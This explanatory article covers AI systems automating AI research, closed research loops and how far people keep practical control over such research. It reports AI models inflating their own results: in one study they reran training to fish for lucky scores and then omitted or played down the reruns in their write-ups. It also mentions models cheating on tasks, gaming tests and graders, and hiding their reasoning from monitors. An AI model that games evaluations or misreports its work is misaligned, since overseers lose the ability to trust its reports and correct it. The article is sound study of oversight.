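# Fully autonomous recursive self-improvement and human control over AI research

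## How AI systems are built and how much of the work AI now does

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which are then better at building the next ones. A partial version is already under way. At Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, AI wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase in May 2026. At OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, AI systems now work more hours than the researchers do. People still choose what to work on and decide what to do with the results. If AI systems took over those parts as well, the research would become a closed loop in which AI systems would propose, carry out, judge and adopt each change without needing a person at any step. People might then lose the practical ability to steer the research while keeping the formal authority to stop it.

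Alan Turing suggested in a 1951 lecture that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers, and that people should expect the machines to take control at some stage. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that because designing machines is intellectual work, a machine that surpassed every person at intellectual work could design even better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow.

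### From an idea to a working model

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. It is a neural network, a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers write a procedure that sets these numbers instead of setting them by hand. Much AI research is a search for better procedures, better data and more efficient ways of using both.

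The work starts with choosing what to try. A researcher may propose a change to the network's design, a new mixture of data or a different way of scoring the model's answers. Companies have more ideas than they have computing power to test, so researchers first train small models with and without the change and compare the results. Some improvements in small models disappear in large ones, and a large part of what researchers call taste is the ability to judge which small-model results to trust.

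The ideas that survive go into pretraining, the longest and usually the most expensive run. The model repeatedly predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) in an enormous body of text and other data. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm slightly adjusts every parameter to make the correct tokens more likely. Engineers monitor the run for weeks or months because faulty chips or a bad setting can spoil it.

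Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is roughly one addition or multiplication. For a standard network, engineers estimate the figure for pretraining as

C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. The six comes from about two operations per parameter to make each prediction and four to work out the correction. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of training data therefore needs about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The research group Epoch AI found that the training compute of frontier models grew about fourfold a year between 2018 and May 2024.

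Pretraining produces a model with broad knowledge but no settled way of behaving, so developers use post-training to shape its behaviour. They show the model examples of good answers, then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task such as repairing a faulty program. A test or another model scores the attempt, and the algorithm strengthens whatever led to high scores. Much of the work on alignment, the effort to make an AI system's aims and behaviour match what people intend, happens during post-training. Some research tasks, such as writing code for experiments, occur in every stage of training, which is partly why Epoch AI's *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026), a proposed catalogue of the tasks in AI research, rejects a division by training stage.

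Post-training also makes a model usable as an agent, which is a model running inside software that lets it act. An agent reads files, writes and runs code, checks the results and picks its next step, sometimes continuing this way for hours. It can also start other agents and give them work.

Evaluation comes next, though in practice it goes on throughout. Staff measure what the model can do, look for dangerous abilities such as breaking into computer systems, and check how it behaves under pressure. Managers then decide whether to release the model, hold it back, train it further or use it inside the company, which is called internal deployment. This often comes well before any public release. Anthropic's researchers, for example, were working with a model called Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026, while it was still internal. Internal deployment matters to recursive self-improvement because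 it is how a new model first starts working on its successor.

### What the companies report

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, June 2026) gives the fullest account of AI's part in this work. Before the company launched its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025, Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of Anthropic's merged code (code that has passed review and joined the shared codebase). By May 2026 it wrote more than 80%. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. On the most open-ended coding tasks, Claude succeeded 76% of the time in May, as judged by another copy of Claude, up 50 percentage points in six months.

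As a small test of research engineering, Anthropic also asks each new model to make the code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible without breaking it. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. The size of the speed-up depends on how inefficient the starting code was, as Anthropic concedes, so comparing models is more informative than any single result.

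Code is only one product of a laboratory, and in September 2026 the company tried to cover the rest. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that developers publish how much of their research AI performs, along with figures on oversight and on the use of computing power. For the first of these Anthropic borrowed the scale that Epoch AI had drawn up in June:

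| Level | AI's part | People's part |
|---|---|---|
| 0, not used | None | All of the work |
| 1, marginal | Occasional lookups, brainstorming or polishing | The work, done as before |
| 2, assists | Speeds up or improves parts of the task | Drive most of it and review everything |
| 3, collaborates | Does large pieces under close direction | Make the decisions and join the pieces |
| 4, leads | Completes most of the task from a general request | Supervise, correct course and approve the output |
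| 5, autonomous | Does the task from end to end | Little or nothing |

Claude "led" about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development by August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, according to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家. More than 90% of the work was rated "collaborates" or higher, and none was rated "autonomous". Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July 2026 work records and internal messages and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail, with 378 at the finest level. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude grader rated Claude's level of involvement.

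The rise from under 1% to 26% in six months is steep partly because of how the index works. If more than 90% of the work is at level 3 or above and 26% is at level 4, then about two thirds is at level 3. A fairly modest improvement in the model can move many of those tasks to level 4 at once, so the share could jump again. The grading is also not very reliable. Epoch AI called its own ratings "quite subjective", and at Anthropic the grader was a version of the system being studied. The scale also records who does the work, not how well people understand it. A task that AI "leads" gets a 4 whether the person who approves the output understands it thoroughly or hardly at all.

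OpenAI reports how much its research organisation uses AI, but not what share of its code AI writes. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 6 September 2026) reports that agents in the research organisation ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, the agents' total was smaller than the humans'. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at public prices, and the heaviest tenth of users more than $7,000. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that this spending has recently been doubling roughly every month. The number of experiments per researcher was also the highest since tracking began in January 2025, although OpenAI's computing power had grown as well.

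These figures measure quantity, and an hour of an agent's running time is not necessarily worth an hour of a researcher's. OpenAI's breakdown by type of work is more informative. In January 2026 the agents mostly wrote code for research and infrastructure. By August they also did a good deal of technical troubleshooting and monitored training runs, while high-level planning remained a minimal fraction of their output. That fraction is measured in tokens, and plans are short, so it is weak evidence about who does the planning. Researchers still had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

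Google's best-known figure dates from October 2024, when its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code, which engineers then reviewed. Google makes many products besides AI models, so the figure is only loosely related to AI research.

### Why a share of code is not a share of progress

Suppose that writing code takes up half of a researcher's time and that AI makes it eight times faster. If the other half takes as long as before, the whole job takes 1/2 + 1/16 of the old time, a speed-up of about 1.8. Even if writing code took no time, the speed-up could not exceed 2. By Amdahl's law, if a share p of the work becomes s times faster, the whole becomes 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s) times faster. As s grows, the part that has not been sped up soon takes up most of the time.

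At Anthropic, human review of code became a bottleneck once AI was producing so much of it. OpenAI says that research requires people to design an improvement, write tests for it, build the infrastructure, catch the bugs and fit the result into a main training run, and that a failure at any step can hold up the rest. Computing power is also a limit, since an experiment that an agent writes in a minute may occupy the chips for a week.

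The formula is too strict in assuming that researchers keep doing the same mix of tasks. When code takes less effort to write, they can try things they would once have skipped. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, which evaluates AI systems, allowed for such effects and concluded that eight times as much code implies more than double the output per researcher, though some of his colleagues disagree. His estimate assumes that a line of code is as valuable as it was before 2025. Anthropic itself doubts this, and writes that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

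Anthropic's other figures are smaller the more directly they measure research. In a March 2026 poll of 130 staff on its research teams, the median respondent reported about four times the output they would have had without AI, and Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), Anthropic said in its August risk report that Claude wrote a "large majority" of merged code, but that research was not yet moving twice as fast as it would without AI. Outsiders have trouble checking these claims. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative. Tom's Hardware also pointed out that Anthropic's June account does not separate the gains from AI's work from those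 due to more computing power, more data and human research.

The work left to people is mostly judging which problem to take up, which results to believe and when to give up on an approach. Anthropic tested part of this judgement by collecting 129 moments from real sessions when a researcher had taken an unhelpful detour, showing various models the work up to that point and asking for the next step. A copy of Claude that could see how the session had ended then compared each model's suggestion with what the researcher had done. The best model of November 2025 won 51% of these comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026. On 127 other moments, where the researcher had chosen well, the models won only about 20%. Claude was therefore getting better at spotting mistakes but was still well behind researchers when they made good choices. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026)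 reports that when recent models had to invent a training method alone, the best achieved 15% of the gain from a human invention.

Anthropic replies that judgement may matter less than researchers think. It argues that ideas on the scale of the transformer, the network design behind current models, arrive years apart, and that most progress in between comes from scaling something up, finding what breaks and fixing it. This accurately describes much of the work and explains why agents have been so useful, but it does not establish how much of the remaining progress depends on the few decisions that people still make.

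### The companies' timetables

In October 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced that the company aimed to build an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and a "legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028. The second system would handle entire research projects on its own (Harvey, 2025, *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI’s Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028*).

OpenAI declared on 6 September 2026 that it had met the first goal, a research intern, "according to our measurements". It defines a research intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's published success and intervention rates make the claim believable, but the company set the goal, defined it and judged the result itself. The emphasis had also shifted slightly, from a system that would significantly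 accelerate human research, as The Decoder described it when reporting on the original roadmap, to the tasks the system can do. Task performance is easier to check, but whether it accelerates research has to be argued separately. OpenAI has kept the second goal and its March 2028 date.

Other companies have given looser dates. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in 2025 that an automated AI researcher was a few years away. In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Axios that he saw a more than 60% chance that an AI model would fully train its successor by the end of 2028 (*Behind the Curtain*, 2026). OpenAI's target falls in the same year, but OpenAI now describes its automated researcher as working under human supervision, whereas a model that fully trains its successor might leave people with nothing to do except watch.

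## When an AI research loop counts as fully autonomous

OpenAI's supervised researcher and Clark's model that fully trains its successor would both count as recursive self-improvement, but so would much simpler systems. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, surveyed 1,250 papers posted since 2024 and found that researchers use the same family of terms ("self-refine", "self-play", "self-evolve") for a model that corrects its own draft and for an agent that rewrites its own code. Anyone forecasting or regulating self-improving AI has to specify which kind they mean.

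### Recursion and closure

AI research is recursive if each round produces AI systems that then do the next round of research better than the previous systems would have. Using an AI system to design better wind turbines is not recursive in this sense, because the turbines cannot do the next round of design.

An AI research loop is closed if no person does a necessary step in proposing, carrying out, judging or adopting the changes. One test is whether the research would continue if everyone at the company went on holiday for three months. If it would stop at some point to wait for a decision, the loop is open at that point. People who launched the research, pay for the chips or could switch them off are not doing a step, since the cycle carries on without them. People may therefore still be able to stop a closed loop.

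A loop can be closed to different degrees. Epoch AI's catalogue of AI research lists over sixty tasks, and AI systems may do some of them alone, some with help and some not at all. Full closure can't be measured by averaging over these tasks, because a laboratory could hand all but one of them to AI and still have an open loop if the remaining task was deciding which model to keep. Anthropic's 26% is therefore weak evidence of how close the company is to a closed loop.

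Chen and colleagues sort the literature by what the system improves and by how far the loop is closed. The system may improve its behaviour in use (its answers, its memory or the software around the model), its parameters through further training, the evaluator that scores its work, or the research process itself. With a human in the loop, a person reviews each change. With a human on the loop, an automatic signal such as a set of tests evaluates the changes, while people audit the outcomes and decide what to deploy. In a closed loop, the system produces, checks and applies its own improvements without human review.

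Nearly all of the 1,250 papers in the survey describe systems with a human on the loop, and only 139 are about automated research. But companies publish only part of their work, so the survey may well miss the most advanced loops.

Chen and colleagues also distinguish bounded self-refinement from open-ended recursive self-improvement. A bounded system improves as measured by an evaluator it cannot change, while an open-ended one also changes the evaluator or the process by which it improves. A loop can be fully closed and still bounded, as when a program runs all night making one piece of code faster. Arguments about losing control of AI research mostly concern loops that are closed, recursive and open-ended, and the survey found very few systems close to that.

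### How a loop tells better from worse

Without people, a loop needs some other way to decide whether a change is an improvement. Chen and colleagues rank the available evaluators from the most to the least reliable:

| Evaluator | Example | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Formal verifier | A program that checks every step of a mathematical proof | Works only where the goal has an exact formal statement |
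| Execution feedback | Running code against tests, or scoring a model on a benchmark | Wrong code can pass the tests, and systems eventually learn to game any fixed benchmark |
| Learned judge | A language model that marks another model's work | The judge's own competence sets the limit, and a model in training can learn to please it |
| Self-assessment | A model's confidence in its answer, or the agreement among several of its answers | Cheap, but very easy to game |

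AI systems have achieved the most where the evaluator is strong. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) lists recent results that include a proof that fluid flow can blow up in the forced Navier–Stokes problem, and hundreds of mathematical manuscripts that a model generated in a single batch, many in a form a computer can check. With a proof checker, a system can try thousands of ideas and keep only the correct ones.

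Self-assessment does much worse. In one experiment described by Chen and colleagues, models from three companies criticised and rewrote their own answers for ten rounds with no outside check. The amount of new information in each revision fell by 55%, and the models were mostly rewording their earlier answers. A single verification step in the third round was enough to restart progress. When a model judges its own work, its judgements come from the same source as its mistakes, so training on those judgements can strengthen the mistakes it is most confident about.

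The ranking summarizes a very young literature, and Chen and colleagues call it a qualitative pattern rather than a measured law. But it helps explain why people still choose the research directions. Checking how an experiment was executed is fairly easy, because the code runs or crashes and the score goes up or down. It may take months to learn whether the experiment was worth doing, and no test suite exists for that.

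Choosing a direction involves two abilities, according to Chen and colleagues. One is judging an existing proposal, which resembles other kinds of evaluation and which researchers have begun to measure. The SoundnessBench benchmark contains 1,099 research proposals reconstructed from submissions to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, along with the reviewers' scores for soundness. All twelve frontier models tested tended to rate the proposals too favourably, a problem that better judges could fix.

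The other ability is thinking of questions worth asking and noticing when an old question has stopped mattering. A loop can have an accurate evaluator and steadily rising scores while it optimises something that no longer matters. Nothing inside the loop would reveal the problem, because the scores only measure progress on the question already chosen.

This argument shows that a closed loop might do poor research, but not that one is impossible. A company could let AI systems with mediocre taste choose research directions and make up for it by running a very large number of experiments. If Anthropic is right that most progress comes from scaling things up and fixing what breaks, this approach might work quite well.

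### Things that resemble a closed loop

In self-play, a model produces its own training problems. In one method, R-Zero, a "challenger" sets problems at the limit of what a "solver" can manage. Both start from the same model and improve together without any tasks written by people. A training run needs no human intervention, but the two copies do not redesign the method that trains them, and researchers decide whether to run it and what to do with the resulting model. Self-play therefore automates only part of the research process.

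Automated tuning is more limited. A program tries different settings for a training run, such as how much to adjust the parameters at each step, and keeps the best combination. People decide which settings it may vary and over what range. The resulting model may be better, but the tuning program itself doesn't improve.

Training on synthetic data, meaning data that AI systems produce, comes closer to recursion. Genewein and colleagues consider it a partial form of recursive improvement when AI systems create or select better training data for the next generation, and think this is plausibly happening already. People usually design the process and check the outcome, so the loop is not closed. Without such checks, Chen and colleagues note, models that train repeatedly on only their own output lose the rarer parts of what they had learned and degenerate.

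Human research with AI tools may be very productive without forming a closed loop. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants were randomly assigned Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 and had eight hours of active work to make a training script run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others did in eight, so they were 1.8 times as fast. Participants in both groups still directed the work, so the loop was not closed.

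### Testing the definition on real systems

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, released a small program called autoresearch in March 2026. According to techntrek (2026), it has three files. The agent may not edit the first, which prepares the data, but can freely rewrite the second, which trains a small language model. A person writes the third, which contains instructions in plain English. The agent changes the training code, runs it for exactly five minutes and checks the model's validation bits per byte, a score that measures how well the model predicts text it has not seen. Karpathy, quoted in Garry's List, describes the agent as working in an autonomous loop and accumulating the changes that lower the score.

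All four steps happen without a person, so autoresearch is a closed loop on a very small scale. It is not recursive, because the agent is a large commercial model improving a tiny one that will never do research. It is also bounded, because the agent cannot change how the tiny model is scored.

*From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) tested whether agents get better at this kind of work by learning from earlier tasks. Across 32 tasks, this experience left the final results about unchanged on average. Agents running in Anthropic's Claude Code did better with it in about 34% of comparisons, and agents in OpenAI's Codex did better in about 52%.

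AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, has the opposite combination, a loop that is weakly recursive but open. Language models propose changes to a program, an automatic evaluator scores each version, and the system builds on the best ones. It found faster code for multiplying matrices, a better way to schedule work in Google's data centres and simpler circuits for AI chips. The loop is recursive because these results improve the infrastructure on which Google develops AI. The recursion is weak because a simpler chip circuit, for example, makes research cheaper without automating it. The loop is open because people pick the problems and supply the evaluators.

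The AI Scientist, a pipeline Lu and colleagues published in *Nature* in March 2026, covers much more of the research process. It generates a machine-learning research idea, runs the experiments, writes a paper and reviews it. An early version cost around $15 a paper. In 2025, the developers submitted three papers from a later version to blind review at a conference workshop, and one scored above the acceptance threshold. They then withdrew it, as they had agreed beforehand.

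The AI Scientist lacks the adoption step that the definition requires. Its pipeline ends with a paper, and the findings do not change the system that wrote it. The quality of AI-written papers is also hard to establish. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026), an automated reviewer gave papers by Claude Code an average score of 5.45, slightly above the 5.42 average for human submissions to ICLR. Chen and colleagues report that the comparison looked less favourable to Claude Code once reviewers examined the code and data behind the papers, and once people checked the reviews.

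Anthropic's automated researchers did better than people on a problem from alignment research. In April 2026 Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, set agents to work on how to train a strong model when the only supervision comes from a weaker one. The weak model stands in for people who have to supervise an AI system more capable than they are. The measure of success is "performance gap recovered", which *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning* (2024) defines as

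PGR = (S − W) / (C − W).

Here W is the weak teacher's score, C is the strong model's score at its full capability, and S is the strong model's score after learning from the weak teacher. If W is 60, C is 80 and S is 70, the strong model has recovered half of the gap between W and C.

Two Anthropic researchers spent seven days refining four of the most promising existing methods and recovered 23% of the gap. In five more days, nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 recovered 97%, for about $18,000. Each agent had its own workspace, a vague starting direction, a forum for sharing results and access to a server that scored its attempts. The agents worked far longer in total, 800 hours against perhaps 110 for the two researchers, assuming eight-hour days. The Decoder reported that the gains vanished in production.

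People chose the problem, the measure and the starting directions, and the scores came from outside the agents' workspaces. The student and the teacher were small models from the Qwen family, so success did not make Claude a better researcher. The experiment was autonomous for several days but neither recursive nor open-ended. In August 2026, Anthropic published a follow-up in which agents looked for training methods to reduce ten alignment failures, including deception and flattery. Their best method beat ideas from experienced researchers and still worked on a model 4.5 times as large, which partly addresses the worry that such results do not carry over.

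Chen and colleagues describe A-Evolve-Training as the published system closest to a closed loop. Over several weeks and four rounds, it ran the whole post-training of a 30-billion-parameter model. It proposed changes to the data and the training recipe, launched the runs, read the results and decided what to keep, all without human involvement. It scored 0.86 on a public leaderboard, where the best human entry scored 0.87, and came eighth out of roughly 4,000.

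Partway through, the system found that its internal score was reaching record highs while its results on the outside target stayed flat. It began to treat a high internal score as evidence against a change. This small example of a loop correcting its own evaluator counts against the idea that only people can detect when a measure has become unreliable. But the system needed the outside target to detect the problem, and people had set both that target and the range of changes the system could try.

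A commercial example is harder to classify. The Decoder reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol post-trained a smaller model, Luna, after a researcher gave it what OpenAI called a "fairly under-specified prompt". Sol was to find the right settings, choose the chips, launch the training and check that it was running properly. Although one AI model trained another, Luna was not Sol's successor, a person started the job, and training a model with known methods is different from finding better methods.

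### Closure is not the same as ignorance

The definition leaves out whether anyone understands the research. In an imaginary laboratory, AI systems do all of the research, but each change needs approval from a manager, who always gives it without reading the proposal. The loop is open because it would stop without the manager's approval, yet nobody at the laboratory knows what the AI systems are doing.

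A stricter definition would count a human step only if the person's judgement can affect the outcome. A loop in which a manager approves every change without reading it would then be fully autonomous. But it would no longer qualify if the manager rejected any change with a low test score, even though the manager would understand no more about how the changes work.

In the other laboratory, AI systems do all the work and make the final decisions, without waiting for a person at any step. The staff spend their days studying the results, and can explain without help what each change did, why it worked and how it might fail. The loop is fully closed, and the staff understand it very well. The definition allows this combination, although it is doubtful that their understanding would last if the research sped up.

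Whether the loop is closed is therefore a separate question from whether people understand the research. A record of who performed each step can settle the first, but settling the second requires asking people about the research. The distinction matters for control because someone can be present and sign off on research without understanding it.

### What still keeps the loop open

In 2026, agents were worst at inventing methods and judging their own results. Owen and Bye tested both at once by asking GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a post-training technique that would beat a strong existing one. The existing technique was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human invention in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Each model had 3,000 hours of chip time and no internet access, and neither had seen the SDPO paper.

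On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain. It also made training much slower, and when Owen and Bye compared the methods after similar running times, its share fell to 15%. The gain seems to have come from copying older techniques. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Both models overstated their results. They repeated nearly identical training runs to get a good score by chance, and the records of their reasoning show that they knew this would inflate the figures. Fable 5 described the reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" and mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, while Sol left them out. This is a more serious problem for a closed loop than a lack of ideas, because a system that adopts its own changes based on such reports could run for many rounds without improving.

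Newer models did better, but the training data for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 probably included the SDPO paper. Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the method without saying where the idea came from. Fable 5.1 also tried to rebuild it but gave up after several failed experiments. Fable 5 could not match the original result even when given the text of the paper. The difficulty therefore lay in carrying out a known idea as well as in coming up with one.

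The test is demanding because it compares the models with SDPO, a single human invention that succeeded. Most human researchers with the same budget would not have come up with anything as good, so the models' failure to match it does not show that they are worse than a typical researcher.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on research questions that have no single score to improve. They gave the agents the central questions of two unpublished, human-written papers and asked the papers' authors to grade the answers. One question was about the personalities that language models take on and how to control them. The other was how to detect when the data given to a model for tables and spreadsheets no longer resembles the kind of data the model is meant to handle. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of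 model use and extra money for chips.

The authors rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. Before the experiment, the median estimate among twelve of the study's collaborators was a 30% chance of at least a "weak accept". The agents' engineering was good. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments without help. The people running the study stepped in only to fix a software bug, extend the deadline by a day and ask for a more readable draft.

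The agents' mistakes were mostly errors of judgement. They began with sensible ideas, close to the ones the human authors had started with, but dropped them after tests too small to be conclusive. The agent working on personalities had planned 42 hours of exploration but chose an approach after five. Both agents finished with more than half their model budget unspent.

The agents could also send drafts to AI reviewers, including a copy that saw only the finished paper. That copy never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision, and it raised many of the objections the human graders later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of rethinking the experiments.

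Kirgis and colleagues point out that a reliable AI reviewer could be used to train AI systems to do better research, just as tests already help train them to write better code. They cannot tell whether their own reviewers were reliable, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate. If AI reviewers prove reliable, AI could take over the judging step fairly quickly.

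The study cannot give a failure rate because it used only two questions and its graders knew that an AI had written the papers. The authors repeated one question with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own software and saw nearly all of the same failures, so the failures were probably not specific to one model or one set of tools. They do not know how much of the work at a leading laboratory is open-ended in this way. If most of it is raising well-defined scores, agents may already be able to do more of it than these results suggest.

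Both experiments used models that have since been replaced. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that abilities relevant to AI research were growing fast and becoming harder to measure. METR had already met this difficulty when it tried to estimate the length of task, in human working time, that GPT-5.6 Sol could complete in half of its attempts. R&D World reported an estimate of 11.3 hours if attempts in which Sol cheated counted as failures, and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. METR trusted neither number, but it concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research.

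There is less evidence on the newest models. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from the work of Epoch AI, which studies AI rather than building it. None of the models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

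## What it takes for people to control research in practice

People still do necessary steps in AI research, so they could stop it at many points, but that doesn't mean they could steer it. Formal control is the authority to approve or stop research, with or without understanding it. Practical control is the ability to know what is being done in the research, judge it, change its course in time and undo it. A minister who approves every grant has formal control over a country's science but depends on scientists to notice faulty experiments.

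### The four abilities

A laboratory's staff need to know which experiments its AI systems ran, what the systems changed in the training code and data, and which models are already in use inside the company. Logs can record all of this. Companies have also learned a good deal about a model's reasons from its chain of thought, the reasoning steps it writes out as it works. But Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September 2026 that this method was becoming less effective (Fortune, 2026). According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Scientist Urges Safety Limits as AI Research Accelerates*, OpenAI's evaluations indicate that models are getting better at manipulating their reasoning and at working without putting it into words. Staff would then find it harder to learn why an agent took the actions recorded in its logs.

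Someone can know what happened and still misjudge it. GPT-5.6 Sol's write-up for Owen and Bye left out the repeated runs, so a manager who relied on it would have known what the new training method was but overrated the method.

People who want to redirect research, not just stop it, have to work out what to do instead and make the correction before a flawed result shapes the next model. Weekly meetings may be enough for a project that takes a year, but a project that finishes overnight will be over before the next meeting.

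Undoing a change can be hard even if a company stores old versions of its models and code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) points out that once a flaw has passed from research code into a trained model, removing it is expensive because the company has to train the model again. The flaw may also be impossible to detect. If the model has meanwhile produced training data for its successor, staff have to work out how far back to go. A company also cannot take back a model once it has published the parameters.

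### A director with a switch

Suppose AI systems do all the research at a laboratory, and its director has a switch that cuts the power to every chip. The switch works, and no AI system tries to stop her from using it. She receives a report and test results for every proposed change to the next model, and no change goes ahead without her approval. A few of the changes have a hidden fault, such as raising the model's safety scores by teaching it to recognise the tests. She cannot tell the reports on faulty changes from the reports on sound ones.

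Suppose that 2 in every 100 changes are faulty, that rejecting a sound change wastes one week of work, and that approving a faulty one wastes 30. For every 100 changes, the laboratory loses 60 weeks (2 × 30) if she approves everything and 98 weeks (98 × 1) if she rejects everything. Her best policy is therefore to approve every report, so the research goes exactly as it would have gone without her.

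If the director has a colleague who can examine the changes, and who catches 80% of the faulty ones but wrongly rejects 10% of the sound ones, the total loss falls from 60 weeks to about 22. On average, 0.4 faulty changes get through, losing 12 weeks, and the colleague rejects 9.8 sound ones, losing another 9.8 weeks. The director has no more authority than before, so the whole improvement comes from the colleague's ability to judge the changes.

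The switch still has some value without the colleague. If a faulty change wasted 100 weeks instead of 30, approving everything would waste 200 weeks, so the director should reject everything and lose 98 instead. Formal control lets people stop the research altogether, which may be the right decision if the danger is great enough, but it does not help them keep the good changes and reject the bad ones.

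She could also approve everything and shut the system down when something goes wrong. This is sensible if faults appear early and she can reverse the damage. It would deal with a change that makes the model crash, but not one that makes the model behave well only during tests, since she would see nothing wrong until the model was in use.

The director does not need to understand the research herself if she has people who do and some way to tell whether they are right. An organisation can therefore have practical control even if no single member has all of it. The colleague could even be another AI system, but then the director needs a reason to believe the 80% figure other than that system's own reports.

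### Approval without understanding

In 2024 the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings among scientists, called for a ban on AI systems copying or improving themselves "without explicit human approval and assistance". Bodkin and colleagues argue that approving AI-written work without understanding it is meaningless. If they are right, a laboratory whose staff merely sign off on such work would not meet the statement's condition.

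Calling a required signature "meaningless" is a little too strong, because it takes time, leaves a record and makes someone answerable. *Dangers of Closed-Loop AI*, a forum post, makes the more modest case that each required human step gives a person the chance to apply judgement. It compares a nuclear "dead hand", which launches missiles automatically, with a system in which a person must make the final decision to launch. The comparison also shows the limits of the idea, since the officer making that decision knows what a launch is and has some idea of what would justify one, while a manager approving a change to a training method may not know what the change does or what would be a good reason to refuse it.

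Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that a human in the loop helps only if that person "can independently see into the loop", because an agent that has made a mistake may well repeat it in its explanation. They also note that someone using an agent must pursue their own goal while granting permissions, checking whether the agent's choices are accurate, deciding whether its steps are safe and foreseeing the consequences. Developers mostly measure an agent's success by its speed, accuracy and throughput, and treat oversight as a separate matter.

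### What happens to people who only supervise

Research on older kinds of automation gives reason to doubt that people can stay competent just by watching. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) described operators who monitor automated industrial plants and, if something goes wrong, either call someone more experienced or take over. Taking over requires manual skill to stabilise the process and cognitive skill to diagnose the fault. An experienced operator brings the plant to a new level smoothly with very few actions, while an inexperienced one keeps overshooting. These skills fade without practice, and an operator who only monitors gets no practice. Bainbridge wrote that a formerly experienced operator "may now be an inexperienced one", and *AI and the ironies of automation* applies this line to people who check the output of language models.

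Human Factors 101's *The Ironies of Automation* (2020) quotes Bainbridge's observation that automation can make the difficult parts of a job harder by taking away the easy parts. AI research seems to fit this pattern, since agents first took over much of the coding and left the judgement to people. Researchers learn that judgement largely by running small experiments and finding out which results were misleading. If agents run all of these experiments, new researchers may never acquire it.

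More reliable automation does not remove the difficulty. Macroresilience's *Deskilling and The Cul-de-Sac of Near Perfect Automation* (2013) quotes a 1987 remark by Duncan that the more reliable a plant is, the less opportunity its operators have to practise intervening, and the more demanding the remaining interventions become. AI researchers can also fall behind without forgetting anything, because the methods of AI research keep changing. Plant operators mostly do not have this problem, since a plant works in much the same way from year to year.

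People who supervise a machine may also monitor it less closely when it has been performing well. Parasuraman and other psychologists have studied this tendency, called automation complacency, since the early 1990s. Laziness doesn't fully explain it, because a busy person whose checks have found nothing for months can reasonably expect the next one to find nothing, and will be right nearly every time. But complacency isn't inevitable. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment by Mosier and others in which people who felt accountable for their decisions did more to verify a machine's output.

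Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that paying attention is not enough. A vigilant supervisor may notice at once that something is wrong and still be unable to work out which assumption failed or what to do about it. They propose a "cognitive integrity threshold", the minimum understanding that a person in a given role must keep for their oversight to be meaningful. It consists of three capacities:

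- Verification is the ability to find errors in an AI system's output when the output looks plausible.
- Reconstruction is the ability to rebuild the reasoning behind the output, under time pressure and without the system's help.
- Boundary awareness is the ability to recognise that evidence is missing or the task has gone outside safe limits, and to stop or call for help.

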